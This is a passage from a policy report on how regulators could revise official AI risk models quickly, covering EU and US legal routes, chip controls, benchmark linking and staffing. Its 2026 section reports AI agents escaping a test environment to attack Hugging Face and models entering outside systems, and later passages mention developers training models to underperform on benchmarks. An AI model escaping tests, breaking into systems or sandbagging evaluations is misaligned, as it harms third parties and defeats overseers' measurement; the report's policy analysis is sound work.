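Other EU laws have an urgency clause. *Title V Delegated Powers, Implementing Powers and Final Provisions*, part of the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, lets an urgent delegated act enter into force "without delay". The Commission must give its reasons for the urgency. Parliament or the Council can still object after the act takes effect, and the Commission must then repeal it. If the AI Act had such a clause, an urgent change might take about six weeks for testing and expert estimates, plus drafting time, compared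 with at least 5.5 months under the present rules.

The Code of Practice has no emergency clause either. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter asked for one in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, they wanted a regular review about every two years and, in "very rare and exceptional cases", updates that could take effect immediately. The European Commission promised a review at least every two years and said the AI Office might propose a streamlined process, but did not mention emergencies. An update would not bind anyone automatically. The Commission says it will invite signatories to sign the new version, and they can withdraw at any time.

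### Good cause and interim final rules

US agencies can skip the public comments that normally come before a rule if they find "good cause", meaning that asking for comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency publishes this finding with its reasons, and the rule can take effect the same day. Such a rule is often an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency collects comments and may amend the rule in response.

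GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, most commonly on grounds of good cause. Comments submitted after a rule is issued may carry less weight. In GAO's sample, agencies asked for comments on 77 major rules issued this way but never responded to the comments on 26 of them.

Courts check whether an agency had good cause to issue a rule without first taking public comment. In January 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim final rule to let the engine maker Navistar keep selling truck engines that exceeded a pollution limit, as long as it paid a penalty. An appeals court struck the rule down that June because rescuing one company from its own commercial problems was not good cause. But in January 2022, the Supreme Court allowed an interim rule that required vaccination for many healthcare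 workers, because a delay into the winter could have endangered patients.

An AI authority with power to make rules would have a good case for changing the model at once if an incident had revealed a new kind of attack. Its case would be weaker if a benchmark had been near its ceiling for a year, since courts are reluctant to excuse an emergency that an agency created by waiting. The authority would also find it hard to show good cause for an urgent change that spared one developer a delay. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing the triggers in the statute and stating that each counts as good cause.

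### Chip controls and the redesigned chips

The US Commerce Department can change export controls as soon as it has written the new rules. It doesn't need to show good cause, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these controls from the usual comment procedure. In August 2022, the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. The department released a general interim final rule on 7 October, and the rule's chip limits took effect two weeks later.

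The rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 reached both, with values of 4,992 and 600. In November, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering China the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100.

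The department released a revision on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. The rule now covered any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, whatever its data speed. A new limit on performance per square millimetre of chip covered smaller chips that buyers could combine.

Nvidia made its redesign public a month after the first rule, but the government took another year to restrict the redesigned chips. No comment procedure required it to wait. The agency had to study the chips, choose new measures and get agreement within the government, and an emergency power doesn't shorten that work. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the 2023 limits but had fast memory, which helps when running trained AI models. The government required a licence for it in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant licences.

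AI developers could likewise get around a published mapping by lowering an AI model's score on the official benchmark while leaving most of the dangerous ability intact. The 2022 rule was easy to avoid because it covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one. An authority that adds an indicator in an emergency should raise the estimate if the score on either the old or the new indicator is high. It should also test whether a developer can lower the score without making the AI model less dangerous.

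### Temporary drug scheduling and expiry dates

Emergency orders under US drug law expire, unlike the 2022 chip rule, which was called interim but had no expiry date. Since 1984, the Attorney General has been able to place a substance temporarily in schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses this power on the Attorney General's behalf.

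Before it controls a substance permanently, the DEA weighs eight factors and obtains a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department. For a temporary order it weighs only three: how people abuse the substance, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. The DEA must publish notice that it intends to issue the order at least 30 days beforehand. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year if it has begun the procedure for permanent control. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court, but the Supreme Court said in 1991 that a criminal defendant can dispute it.

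The notice period can prevent a mistake. On 31 August 2016, the DEA announced that it would temporarily control two compounds in kratom, a plant that many Americans used for pain. Users and members of Congress protested, and on 13 October the DEA withdrew the notice and asked for comments and scientific evidence instead.

The expiry date worked less well for fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin. The DEA had controlled one variant after another while producers altered the molecule slightly to stay legal, much as Nvidia altered its chips. On 29 December 2017, the DEA gave notice that it would control every substance related to fentanyl by certain chemical changes. The order took effect 39 days later and covered future variants without further revision. Researchers objected that the class might include harmless or medically useful substances and that schedule I made them harder to study.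 When the order's two years ran out, Congress extended the control repeatedly and made it permanent only in July 2025, more than seven years after the first order.

Two years is too long for an emergency parameter in an AI risk model to stay in force, since capabilities that double every four months would double six times in that period. Six months could be too short, because a delegated act takes 5.5 to 8.5 months, not counting drafting. A nine-month term with one three-month extension would usually leave enough time to prepare the full revision.

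The law must also specify what happens when a provisional parameter expires. When a temporary drug order expires, the substance becomes legal again. If a provisional parameter expired in the same way, the old, lower risk estimate would return, even if nobody still believed it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, dealt with a similar gap. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order set placeholder computation thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. For a risk model, the authority could keep publishing the new estimate after the term ends but let the extra duties based on it lapse. This would protect companies from a temporary rule that never ends, while the public would still see the best available figure.

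| Route | Time to take effect | What the authority must show | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interim final rule | On publication | Good cause for skipping prior comments | No automatic expiry | Courts, and comments afterwards |
| US export control | On publication | No good cause needed | No automatic expiry | Little court review |
| Temporary drug scheduling | At least 30 days after notice | Imminent hazard, using three factors | Two years, plus one | Only as a defence in a criminal case |
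| Qualified alert under the AI Act | Two weeks for the AI Office to respond | Reason to suspect a risk, and 31 votes | Changes no parameter | The AI Office may close it |
| Delegated act under the AI Act | Usually three months after adoption | That a change is necessary | No automatic expiry | Veto before it takes effect |
| Urgent delegated act in procurement law | Without delay | Reasons for the urgency | Until an objection | Veto afterwards |

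Temporary drug scheduling is the best starting point for a legal route to change an official risk model at once, because it requires only short notice and less evidence, and the resulting order expires. An AI version would need to cut the notice period to a week or two and allow direct challenges in court.

### The summer of 2026

About 700 AI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face after leaving OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, while Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* puts its start at 9 July. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, gives the dates of the company's August pauses, and the Associated Press reported the September pause.

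| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its AI models entered three organisations' systems during tests |
| 2 August | The Commission can begin to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
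| 28 August | OpenAI ends the hold on its largest planned training run |
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest AI models after further incidents |
| 9 October | The Commission convenes the scientific panel |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents |

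Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training and halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks. Both companies acted well before any regulator did, but they themselves chose what to pause and for how long.

Accounts differ on when the Commission found out. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told it about the incidents before they became public. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar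 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

The August requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring in general. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, and Mätzler to the 24th. The Commission did not ask how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe until November, 113 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. That is almost long enough for one doubling at the four-month rate. The panel met in October at Virkkunen's invitation and does not appear to have issued a qualified alert.

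The AI Act does not clearly cover AI models still under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it does not cover them. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once an AI model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. By then the harm has occurred, so on this reading an official risk model could not impose duties on the test beforehand. A law that creates an official risk model should explicitly cover internal testing.

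With such a law, the authority could have used the missing-pathway trigger within about two weeks of the attack. The Code asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their AI model was involved, so OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July. The first report has to include the chain of events, which is enough to see that no human attacker started it. The analysis of root causes can come later, so the new scenario would have to be provisional.

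By the end of July, there was also enough data for a first estimate of how often such incidents occur. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found the three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs (95% range: one in 16,000 to one in 226,000). At that rate, a developer carrying out a million similar runs a year could expect about 21 incidents, with a range of 4 to 63. The estimate is crude because the runs were not equally risky, the test environments shared configuration errors, and Anthropic could correct those errors afterwards. However, the risk model's previous figure for attacks without a human attacker would have been zero.

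The authority could also have added a provisional parameter for attacks by groups of agents. In the invented example, suppose one attempt in 100 uses ten agents that share their progress and has the 37% chance of success calculated earlier. The expected annual harm rises from $3.4 million to about $10.7 million, even though the other 99 attempts are unchanged. One incident is weak evidence of how often criminals would use such groups, so the parameter would need a wide range and an early expiry date.

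None of this would have prevented the July attack, but it could have raised the official estimate for every developer that ran similar tests, including those that had not yet checked their records. OpenAI's pauses affected only OpenAI. It could also have set a condition for restarting. If the authority accepted at most one escape in 100,000 runs, a developer would need about 300,000 comparable runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. That is more than twice as many runs as Anthropic had reviewed.

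## Can the model be designed to need fewer revisions?

Scheduled reviews and emergency changes both correct an official risk model after its numbers have become inaccurate. An authority can avoid some of these corrections by building a risk model that still gives sensible estimates for AI models that don't exist yet. Several design features help, although each can fail and none can account for a new route to harm. A more radical option is to limit how fast the technology advances.

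### Estimates for scores that no AI model has reached

SaferAI's mapping already avoids some revisions because its experts also gave values for capability levels that no AI model had reached. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues first tried the idea with one benchmark, Cybench, and a single factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* provides similar advance estimates for biological risk, drawn from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. An authority with these answers on file could raise its estimate fivefold as soon as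 an AI model reached those abilities. But the questions were about 2028, as *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains. Vaccines, laboratory security and the number of people who want to cause an epidemic will change after that, so the answers will go out of date even if AI progress stops.

The authority must also decide how far apart to set the levels. In the invented example, suppose experts give success chances for time horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. These five levels cover four doublings, or 16 months if capability doubles every four months. If each level is instead two doublings above the last, five levels cover 32 months with the same number of questions.

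Wider spacing makes the values between the levels less accurate. With a slope of 1, the chance of success per step is 0.119 at 4 hours and 0.5 at 16 hours. A straight line between them gives 0.31 at 8 hours instead of the true 0.269, which raises the estimated harm from $39 million to $59 million a year. That error is modest compared with missing the doubling altogether, which would leave the estimate at $3.4 million. The bigger problem is that wider spacing puts the highest level at a horizon of 1,024 hours, or about half a working year, and the experts have never seen an AI model with a horizon that long.

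### One scale for old and new tests

A wide mapping lasts only as long as its benchmark, so the authority also needs a way to compare scores from different tests. It can start by running a reference protocol, a test protocol that never changes, on every new AI model and a few old ones. Murray and colleagues rejected benchmarks that use another AI system as the judge for a similar reason, since changing the judge would invalidate earlier results. A fixed protocol gradually stops resembling what attackers do, so the authority also needs an up-to-date protocol to estimate current risk, and can use the fixed one to compare AI models over time.

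When AI models reach the ceiling of the reference tasks, item response theory can link them to harder ones. Designers of exams use this method to compare students who answered different questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to compare AI models tested on different benchmarks, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In a standard form of the theory, an AI model's expected score on a benchmark is

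1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong AI models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks and the old one has a difficulty of 0. AI model A scores 80% on the old benchmark, so its capability is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. It scores 20% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2.77. AI model B scores 60% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 3.18. Nobody has to test B on the old benchmark, where the formula predicts a score of 96%.

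A later AI model scores 90% on the new benchmark, which gives it a capability of 4.97 and a predicted score of 99.3% on the old one. If the old benchmark has 40 tasks, as Cybench does, the difference between 96% and 99.3% is little more than one task. But on the common scale, the later AI model is as far ahead of B as B is ahead of A.

The authority could attach its mapping to C instead of to any one benchmark. It could then replace a saturated benchmark without asking the experts to start again. It could also combine benchmarks without multiplying the questions for the experts, who would only have to consider different levels of C. Murray and colleagues plan to explore combined measures of this kind. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the estimated capabilities rise in a roughly straight line over time, although the method doesn't use dates. That regularity makes the scale useful for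 forecasting.

Linking also passes errors on. If testers had used a better scaffold and A had scored 30% on the new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty would be 2.23 instead of 2.77. The authority would then have rated B and every later AI model too high by 0.54. Using several AI models and benchmarks as links reduces this error. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, uses ten benchmarks as anchors. Each had to cover both older and newer AI models and still distinguish between the recent ones. Even so, individual scores often miss the prediction. The typical error is 0.449 on the scale of C − D when a is 1, so an AI model with an expected score of 50% would often score anywhere from 39% to 61%.

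The index also adjusts its least certain estimates towards the average for AI models that entered the market in the same month. This suits a price index, where a few extreme estimates could distort the average, but an authority is looking for unusually dangerous AI models. Suppose a new AI model measures 5 on the capability scale, the others released that month average 3, and the measurement error is as large as the real spread between AI models. The usual correction moves the estimate halfway, to 4, so the new AI model would look less capable only because testers had little data on it.

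A general scale can also miss an AI model trained mainly for hacking, because the model's overall results could be ordinary. The authority therefore needs separate scales for cyberattacks, biology and other dangers.

### Formulas that the authority adopts once

If the law already contains a formula for using new scores and statistics, they can change the official estimate without a new legal act. EU insurance law does this with its monthly adjustment for share prices, and Medicare with the normalisation factor in its risk scores. An AI formula could calculate the chances of success from the best published time horizon, and the damage per attack from the latest yearly statistics. Nobody would have to decide that an update was necessary, so the authority couldn't delay one as the Commission did with its 10²⁵ threshold.

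But the estimate also changes when the method of producing the data changes. Suppose a correction like METR's in March 2026 lowered the measured horizon in the invented example by 20%. With a slope of 1, each step's chance of success would fall from 0.119 to 0.089, and the official estimate would fall from $3.4 million to $1.4 million, although no AI model had become less dangerous. The formula should therefore specify which version of the data it uses, and the authority should approve any change of method before it affects the estimate.

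Companies can also learn to influence a published input. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, quote the economist Jón Danielsson, who warns that any statistical relationship "will break down when used for policy purposes". They study laws that use the cost of developing an AI model, or the computation it took, as a sign of danger. A developer can make both look small by training a new AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and leaving the stronger one out of the accounts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese AI model partly distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the computation spent on DeepSeek-R1.

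Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything a developer spends to produce the final AI model, requiring itemised reports, and setting separate thresholds for cost and computation. With only one threshold, a developer can stay under it by switching between data written by people, which is expensive but needs no computation, and data generated by machines, which is cheap but needs a lot. An automatic risk formula would similarly be harder to manipulate if it used several indicators. Casper and colleagues still expect regulators to revisit thresholds and accounting standards regularly, such as every quarter or every six months. A formula can use current inputs, but someone has to check whether those inputs still measure the right thing.

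### A margin for expected growth

All of these designs still use measurements that get older between updates. If the authority knows roughly how fast capabilities grow, it can allow for the growth in advance by evaluating the mapping at a higher time horizon than the one it measured:

horizon used = measured horizon × 2^((T + L)/D),

where T, L and D are the revision interval, processing lag and doubling time, as before.

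Suppose L is two months and T is six, so the data will be eight months old when the next revision replaces them. If capability doubles every four months, it will double twice in that time, and the authority should evaluate the mapping at four times the measured horizon. In the invented example, that means 16 hours instead of 4. With a slope of 1, each step's chance of success rises from 0.119 to 0.5, and the expected harm rises from $3.4 million to $250 million a year.

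The fixed margin is right only at the end of the period. Before that, it overstates the harm because it includes growth that hasn't happened yet. The authority could instead publish a schedule that raises the margin as the data get older. The next table compares the fixed and rising margins.

| Age of the data | Estimate without a margin | Estimate with a fixed fourfold margin | Estimate with a rising margin | True harm if growth continues | True harm if growth stalls |
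|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, when the revision takes effect | $3.4 million | $250 million | $12 million | $12 million | $3.4 million |
| 4 months | $3.4 million | $250 million | $39 million | $39 million | $3.4 million |
| 6 months | $3.4 million | $250 million | $108 million | $108 million | $3.4 million |
| 8 months, just before the next revision | $3.4 million | $250 million | $250 million | $250 million | $3.4 million |

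If growth stalls on the day of the measurement, the fixed margin makes the official estimate 74 times too high. With a tolerance threshold of $10 million, the authority could hold back AI models for six months even though the actual harm is about a third of the threshold. Developers would lose sales, and companies would have to wait to use the models to find flaws in their own systems. A rising margin would also put the estimate over the threshold, but for the first few months a developer could get back below it with much weaker safeguards.

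The error is smaller if each doubling adds less to the attacker's chances. With a slope of 0.4, the fourfold margin gives an estimate of about $25 million, which is seven times too high if growth stalls. If growth speeds up, the margin is too small. With a slope of 1 and a doubling time of 89 days, the true harm after eight months would be about $620 million, or 2.5 times the estimate with the fixed margin. Without any margin, the estimate would be about 180 times too low.

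The authority can limit the harm from a stall by letting a new measurement cancel the margin. It should apply the full margin when estimating what attackers will be able to do with the best AI model available to them. The full margin is too harsh for a single AI model that the authority has just tested, because although better scaffolds can make a released model more dangerous, its abilities don't normally double every four months.

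### When a score is off the scale

No margin helps once a score lies beyond the highest level that the experts considered. The law can provide a default for this case, so that the authority doesn't have to invent a number under pressure. In the earlier example of a saturated benchmark, each step's success chance stopped at 0.2 and the estimated harm at $16 million. A cautious default would assume that a step always succeeds once its indicator is off the scale. If one of the three steps depends on that indicator, the estimate becomes

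50 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 × $10 million = $80 million.

If all three steps depend on it, the estimate is $2 billion. That is so far above the last value on the scale that companies could reasonably call it arbitrary. A compromise is to use the highest value the experts thought plausible, which is still a guess, but one they have explained.

A strict default gives developers a reason to help the authority find harder tests, because a better test could lower their estimate. It also gives them a reason to train an AI model to fail a few tasks so that it scores just below the ceiling. And it doesn't solve the original problem, since the estimate is still the same for every AI model beyond the ceiling. The authority may even become less willing to replace the benchmark, because a high estimate protects it from blame if something goes wrong. A default is therefore useful for the months it takes to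 prepare a new indicator, and the law should set a deadline for that work.

### Language models in place of experts

Preparing a new indicator is slow mainly because experts must judge what each score implies. Language models could make those judgements much faster. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) is named after the Delphi method, on which SaferAI based its expert survey. It argues that if language models' forecasting skill carries over to risk estimates, the models could produce thousands of estimates cheaply enough to keep up with new threats. An authority could also save each version of the simulated expert panel for others to audit.

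SaferAI has tested this idea on its scenario of ransomware attacks against small firms. Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists and compared its estimates with those of the nine human experts. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The human experts also estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

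The gap in total risk can be so large because the risk model multiplies several quantities. In the invented example, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per success. If a simulated panel put all three 70% too low, the expected harm would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of its proper value, falling from $3.4 million to about $91,000. This is the worst case, since 70% was the largest difference, but it understates the risk, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

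The human answers are not a perfect standard either. One expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline, which would mean AI made attackers less effective, and another gave the same estimate for every task, however hard. The simulated panel was consistent in one test. When Murray and colleagues gave it the same AI models' scores on two different benchmarks, its estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human ones did, which would make the official estimate look more certain than it is.

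The objection to benchmarks with an AI judge also applies to a simulated panel whenever the developer replaces the underlying language model. That developer may be a company whose products the authority assesses. An authority that relied on a simulated panel would need to keep a fixed version of it and compare it with a second panel built on another company's model.

The SaferAI results come from a single scenario, but they suggest that simulated experts could sensibly estimate the probabilities, where their answers were close to the human ones, while people estimate the quantities. If three of a scenario's ten factors are quantities, each human expert would give 15 estimates instead of 50. The authority could then repeat the exercise more often or cover more scenarios.

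### Changes that no formula absorbs

All of these designs assume that the risk model contains the right scenarios. If a new pathway to harm is missing, updating the model's numbers will not add it. For example, experts described to Murray and colleagues an attack in which the attacker, target and method would all be new: an AI agent might one day attack self-driving cars with a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

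Engineers sometimes allow for routes they haven't thought of by adding a leak term, a small probability that the harmful event happens in some other way. With a leak of λ, the chance that an attempt succeeds in the invented example is

1 − (1 − λ)(1 − 0.119³).

If λ is one in a thousand, the expected harm rises from $3.4 million to $5.4 million. Murray and colleagues set this leak term to zero for simplicity. An authority should probably include one, but would have little evidence for how large to make it. The term also applies only to attempts that the risk model already counts, so it doesn't cover an attack with no human attacker.

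Designs that make the numbers last longer can make this problem worse. SaferAI chose mostly familiar attacks for estimates that look 12 months ahead, but an authority might keep the same structure for three years because its formulas still produce a new number every month.

### Slowing the technology instead

Under the age limit T + L ≤ kD, a government could also avoid outdated numbers by slowing the growth in capabilities, which would lengthen the doubling time D, instead of revising faster. If the data will be eight months old and the authority accepts only one missed doubling, the doubling time has to be at least eight months, twice the four-month estimate.

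*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for limits of this kind. In its model, one firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. As the technology grows, society gains more if it is good and loses more if it is bad, and at first nobody knows which it is. People learn by scaling up, which reveals new effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it takes more risk than society would want, either because it doesn't bear all of the harm or because it receives an outsized share of the gains.

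A small invented case shows why waiting can be valuable. A technology brings a benefit of 1 a year if it is good and a harm of 10 a year if it is bad, and the chance that it is bad is 20%. After a year, everyone will know which it is. Because nobody can reverse the decision, scaling up now has an expected value to society over two years of

2 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10) = −2.4.

Waiting a year, and then scaling up only if the technology is good, is worth 0.8. But a firm that bears a tenth of the harm expects 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 from scaling up now, so it goes ahead.

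An adaptive speed limit prevents this by capping how far the firm may scale in each period. The firm pays nothing if it stays within the cap and faces an unlimited penalty if it exceeds it. The regulator sets the cap at the level to which it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows so far, and updates the cap as it learns more. In the invented case, the cap is zero in the first year and rises in the second if the technology turns out to be good.

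Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy of taxes or limits gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. The regulator doesn't know how much the firm has learned or exactly how much risk it likes to take. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing extra, so society can't do better than if the regulator controlled the technology directly. The speed limit guarantees at least that result. A firm that knows more may choose to stay below the limit. Since the firm takes more risk than society would, any delay worthwhile for the firm is worthwhile for society too.

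The paper's second result concerns time consistency: a policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where it would clearly do better to abandon it. With finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee. Some other policies offer the same guarantee at the start but use payments that reward the firm for continuing to scale up. The regulator would later want to remove those payments to give a firm with bad news more reason to stop early. Companies have less reason to lobby or wait for a policy change if they can see that the regulator has no reason to make it.

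Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. Their proof also covers only one firm, so it leaves out competition between companies and countries. A firm that obeys a limit may lose its lead to one outside the regulator's reach, and the technology may advance almost as fast. To calculate the limit, the regulator also needs estimates of how likely the technology is to be harmful and how harmful it would be at each scale. An official risk model is supposed to supply those estimates, so a regulator that sets a speed limit still needs a risk model, though it has more time to revise it.

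One simple version of a release limit would bar companies, until the next revision, from releasing any AI model whose capability exceeded the highest level the experts had considered for the risk model. The authority would then never have to apply a default to an AI model in public use. But a release limit doesn't cover danger during development, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

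Calls in 2026 to pace AI development rest on a similar idea. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Pope Leo XIV, who wrote that year in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that politics should be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". They also find that leading AI companies widely agree that the world should take more time to develop safeguards. Their model can account for the benefit of this extra time by letting a bad technology become good, for instance through safety research, which makes waiting more valuable.

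The main objection is that slowing down delays the benefits and some of the learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger AI systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They add that the world may still be some way from needing such a policy. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack taught people something about groups of agents, but the company that was broken into had no part in the test.

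Another objection is that the authority has to measure what it limits. A cap on training computation would have the same gaps as today's computation thresholds, while a cap on test scores would reward developers for hiding their models' abilities. The authority would also still have to revise some parameters, because risk can grow even when the most advanced AI models do not improve, as older ones get cheaper and easier to obtain.

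## What staff, access and money does revision require?

An authority needs staff to test new AI models, question experts and answer companies that dispute the results, however durable its risk model is. A full revision would take about 14 weeks if the authority already had its staff, contracts and access in place. Keeping those in place accounts for most of the cost, so three revisions a year might cost only about 44% more than one. The European Union has the strongest legal right to test AI models but few people to do it. The United Kingdom has more people and money but relies on agreements with developers. The United States also relies on cooperation and has a much smaller budget.

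### The order of the work

| Task | Likely time | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI releases, prices and incidents | All year | Alongside everything else |
| Get access before launch | None with a standing agreement, otherwise weeks or more | Before testing |
| Rerun tests under the reference protocol | 2 weeks | After access |
| Commission uplift studies | Most of a year or longer | Alongside several revisions |
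| Re-estimate parameters | 4 weeks | Before or after testing |
| Review the estimates | 2 weeks | After estimation |
| Consult the public | 4 weeks | After review |
| Answer comments and publish | 2 weeks | After consultation |
| Handle appeals | Months | Alongside the next revision |

The testing time comes from METR's experience, and the month for expert estimates comes from SaferAI's. The four weeks for consultation come from EU delegated acts. The two weeks for review and two weeks for publication are guesses. If these five steps run one after another, they take 14 weeks, or 3.2 months.

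The other tasks need not delay a revision. Uplift studies take too long to finish within one revision (the laboratory trial of novices took more than eight months from start to publication), so their results have to go into the first revision after they finish. Companies can appeal while staff start on the next revision, unless a court suspends the new numbers.

The authority can also shorten the processing lag by testing the AI models last. SaferAI's experts judge hypothetical capability levels, so the authority can finish the mapping, the review and the consultation before it has any real AI model's score. Suppose testing takes two weeks, developers get one week to report errors in their results, and publication takes another week. The test data are then four weeks old when the revision takes effect, instead of 14.

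If regulators tested last, revised every four months and capabilities doubled every four months, capabilities would double 1.2 times before the next revision replaced the test data, instead of 1.8 times. With yearly revisions, they would double 3.2 times instead of 3.8. Companies would also have to comment on the mapping before they knew which version suited them. But testing last doesn't help once a benchmark is saturated, because the experts then have new questions to answer.

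Testing in two weeks is realistic only if there are enough people to read the test records. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says that when an AI agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

### Access before launch

If the authority can test an AI model only after its release, the public is exposed to the new risk during testing. The EU's AI Office can back its demands for documents and evaluations with fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico.

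These powers suit an investigation better than routine testing. According to Mondaq, the AI Office first sends a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. It may then evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. An authority that revised its numbers three times a year would need a standing right to test every leading AI model, even when the developer's documents were adequate. The dispute over the Hugging Face attack showed that it is also unclear how far the AI Act applies before a model is released.

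The UK's AISI has secured access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI models, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This is weak evidence that voluntary access would work for a regulator, because AISI's results do not impose duties on the companies. Developers would have less reason to cooperate if a bad result could raise their official risk estimate and delay a release.

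The European Commission is considering a much deeper form of access, called embedded evaluation. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines it as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's AI models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on it in January 2027. Topics include whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and AI models that developers use only internally, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods.

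Advance notice would be especially useful for an official risk model because a new training method can change what a given score implies. With notice, the authority could start preparing new tasks before the AI model was ready. Access to internal AI models would also reveal progress earlier, as METR found at Anthropic.

The workshop will also discuss when a developer may delay an evaluator's report or redact it, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. The AI Office asks whether such reports should indicate what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. That would help readers, but an authority would still struggle to defend a binding parameter if it couldn't show the evidence to the other companies that have to follow it.

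### Staff and budgets in late 2026

| Body | People | Money | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145, of whom 35 to 40 work on the most advanced AI models | €9 million tender for outside help | Legal powers since 2 August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million planned | Agreements with developers |
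| US centre | No permanent leader | $10 million a year | Voluntary cooperation |

Reports put the EU unit that oversees the most advanced AI models at 36 to about 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in July, and tportal counted 37. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, puts the whole AI Office at about 145 people and says that supervising the most powerful AI models will probably take more than 150. It attributes slow hiring largely to rigid EU pay scales, which cannot easily compete with private AI salaries.

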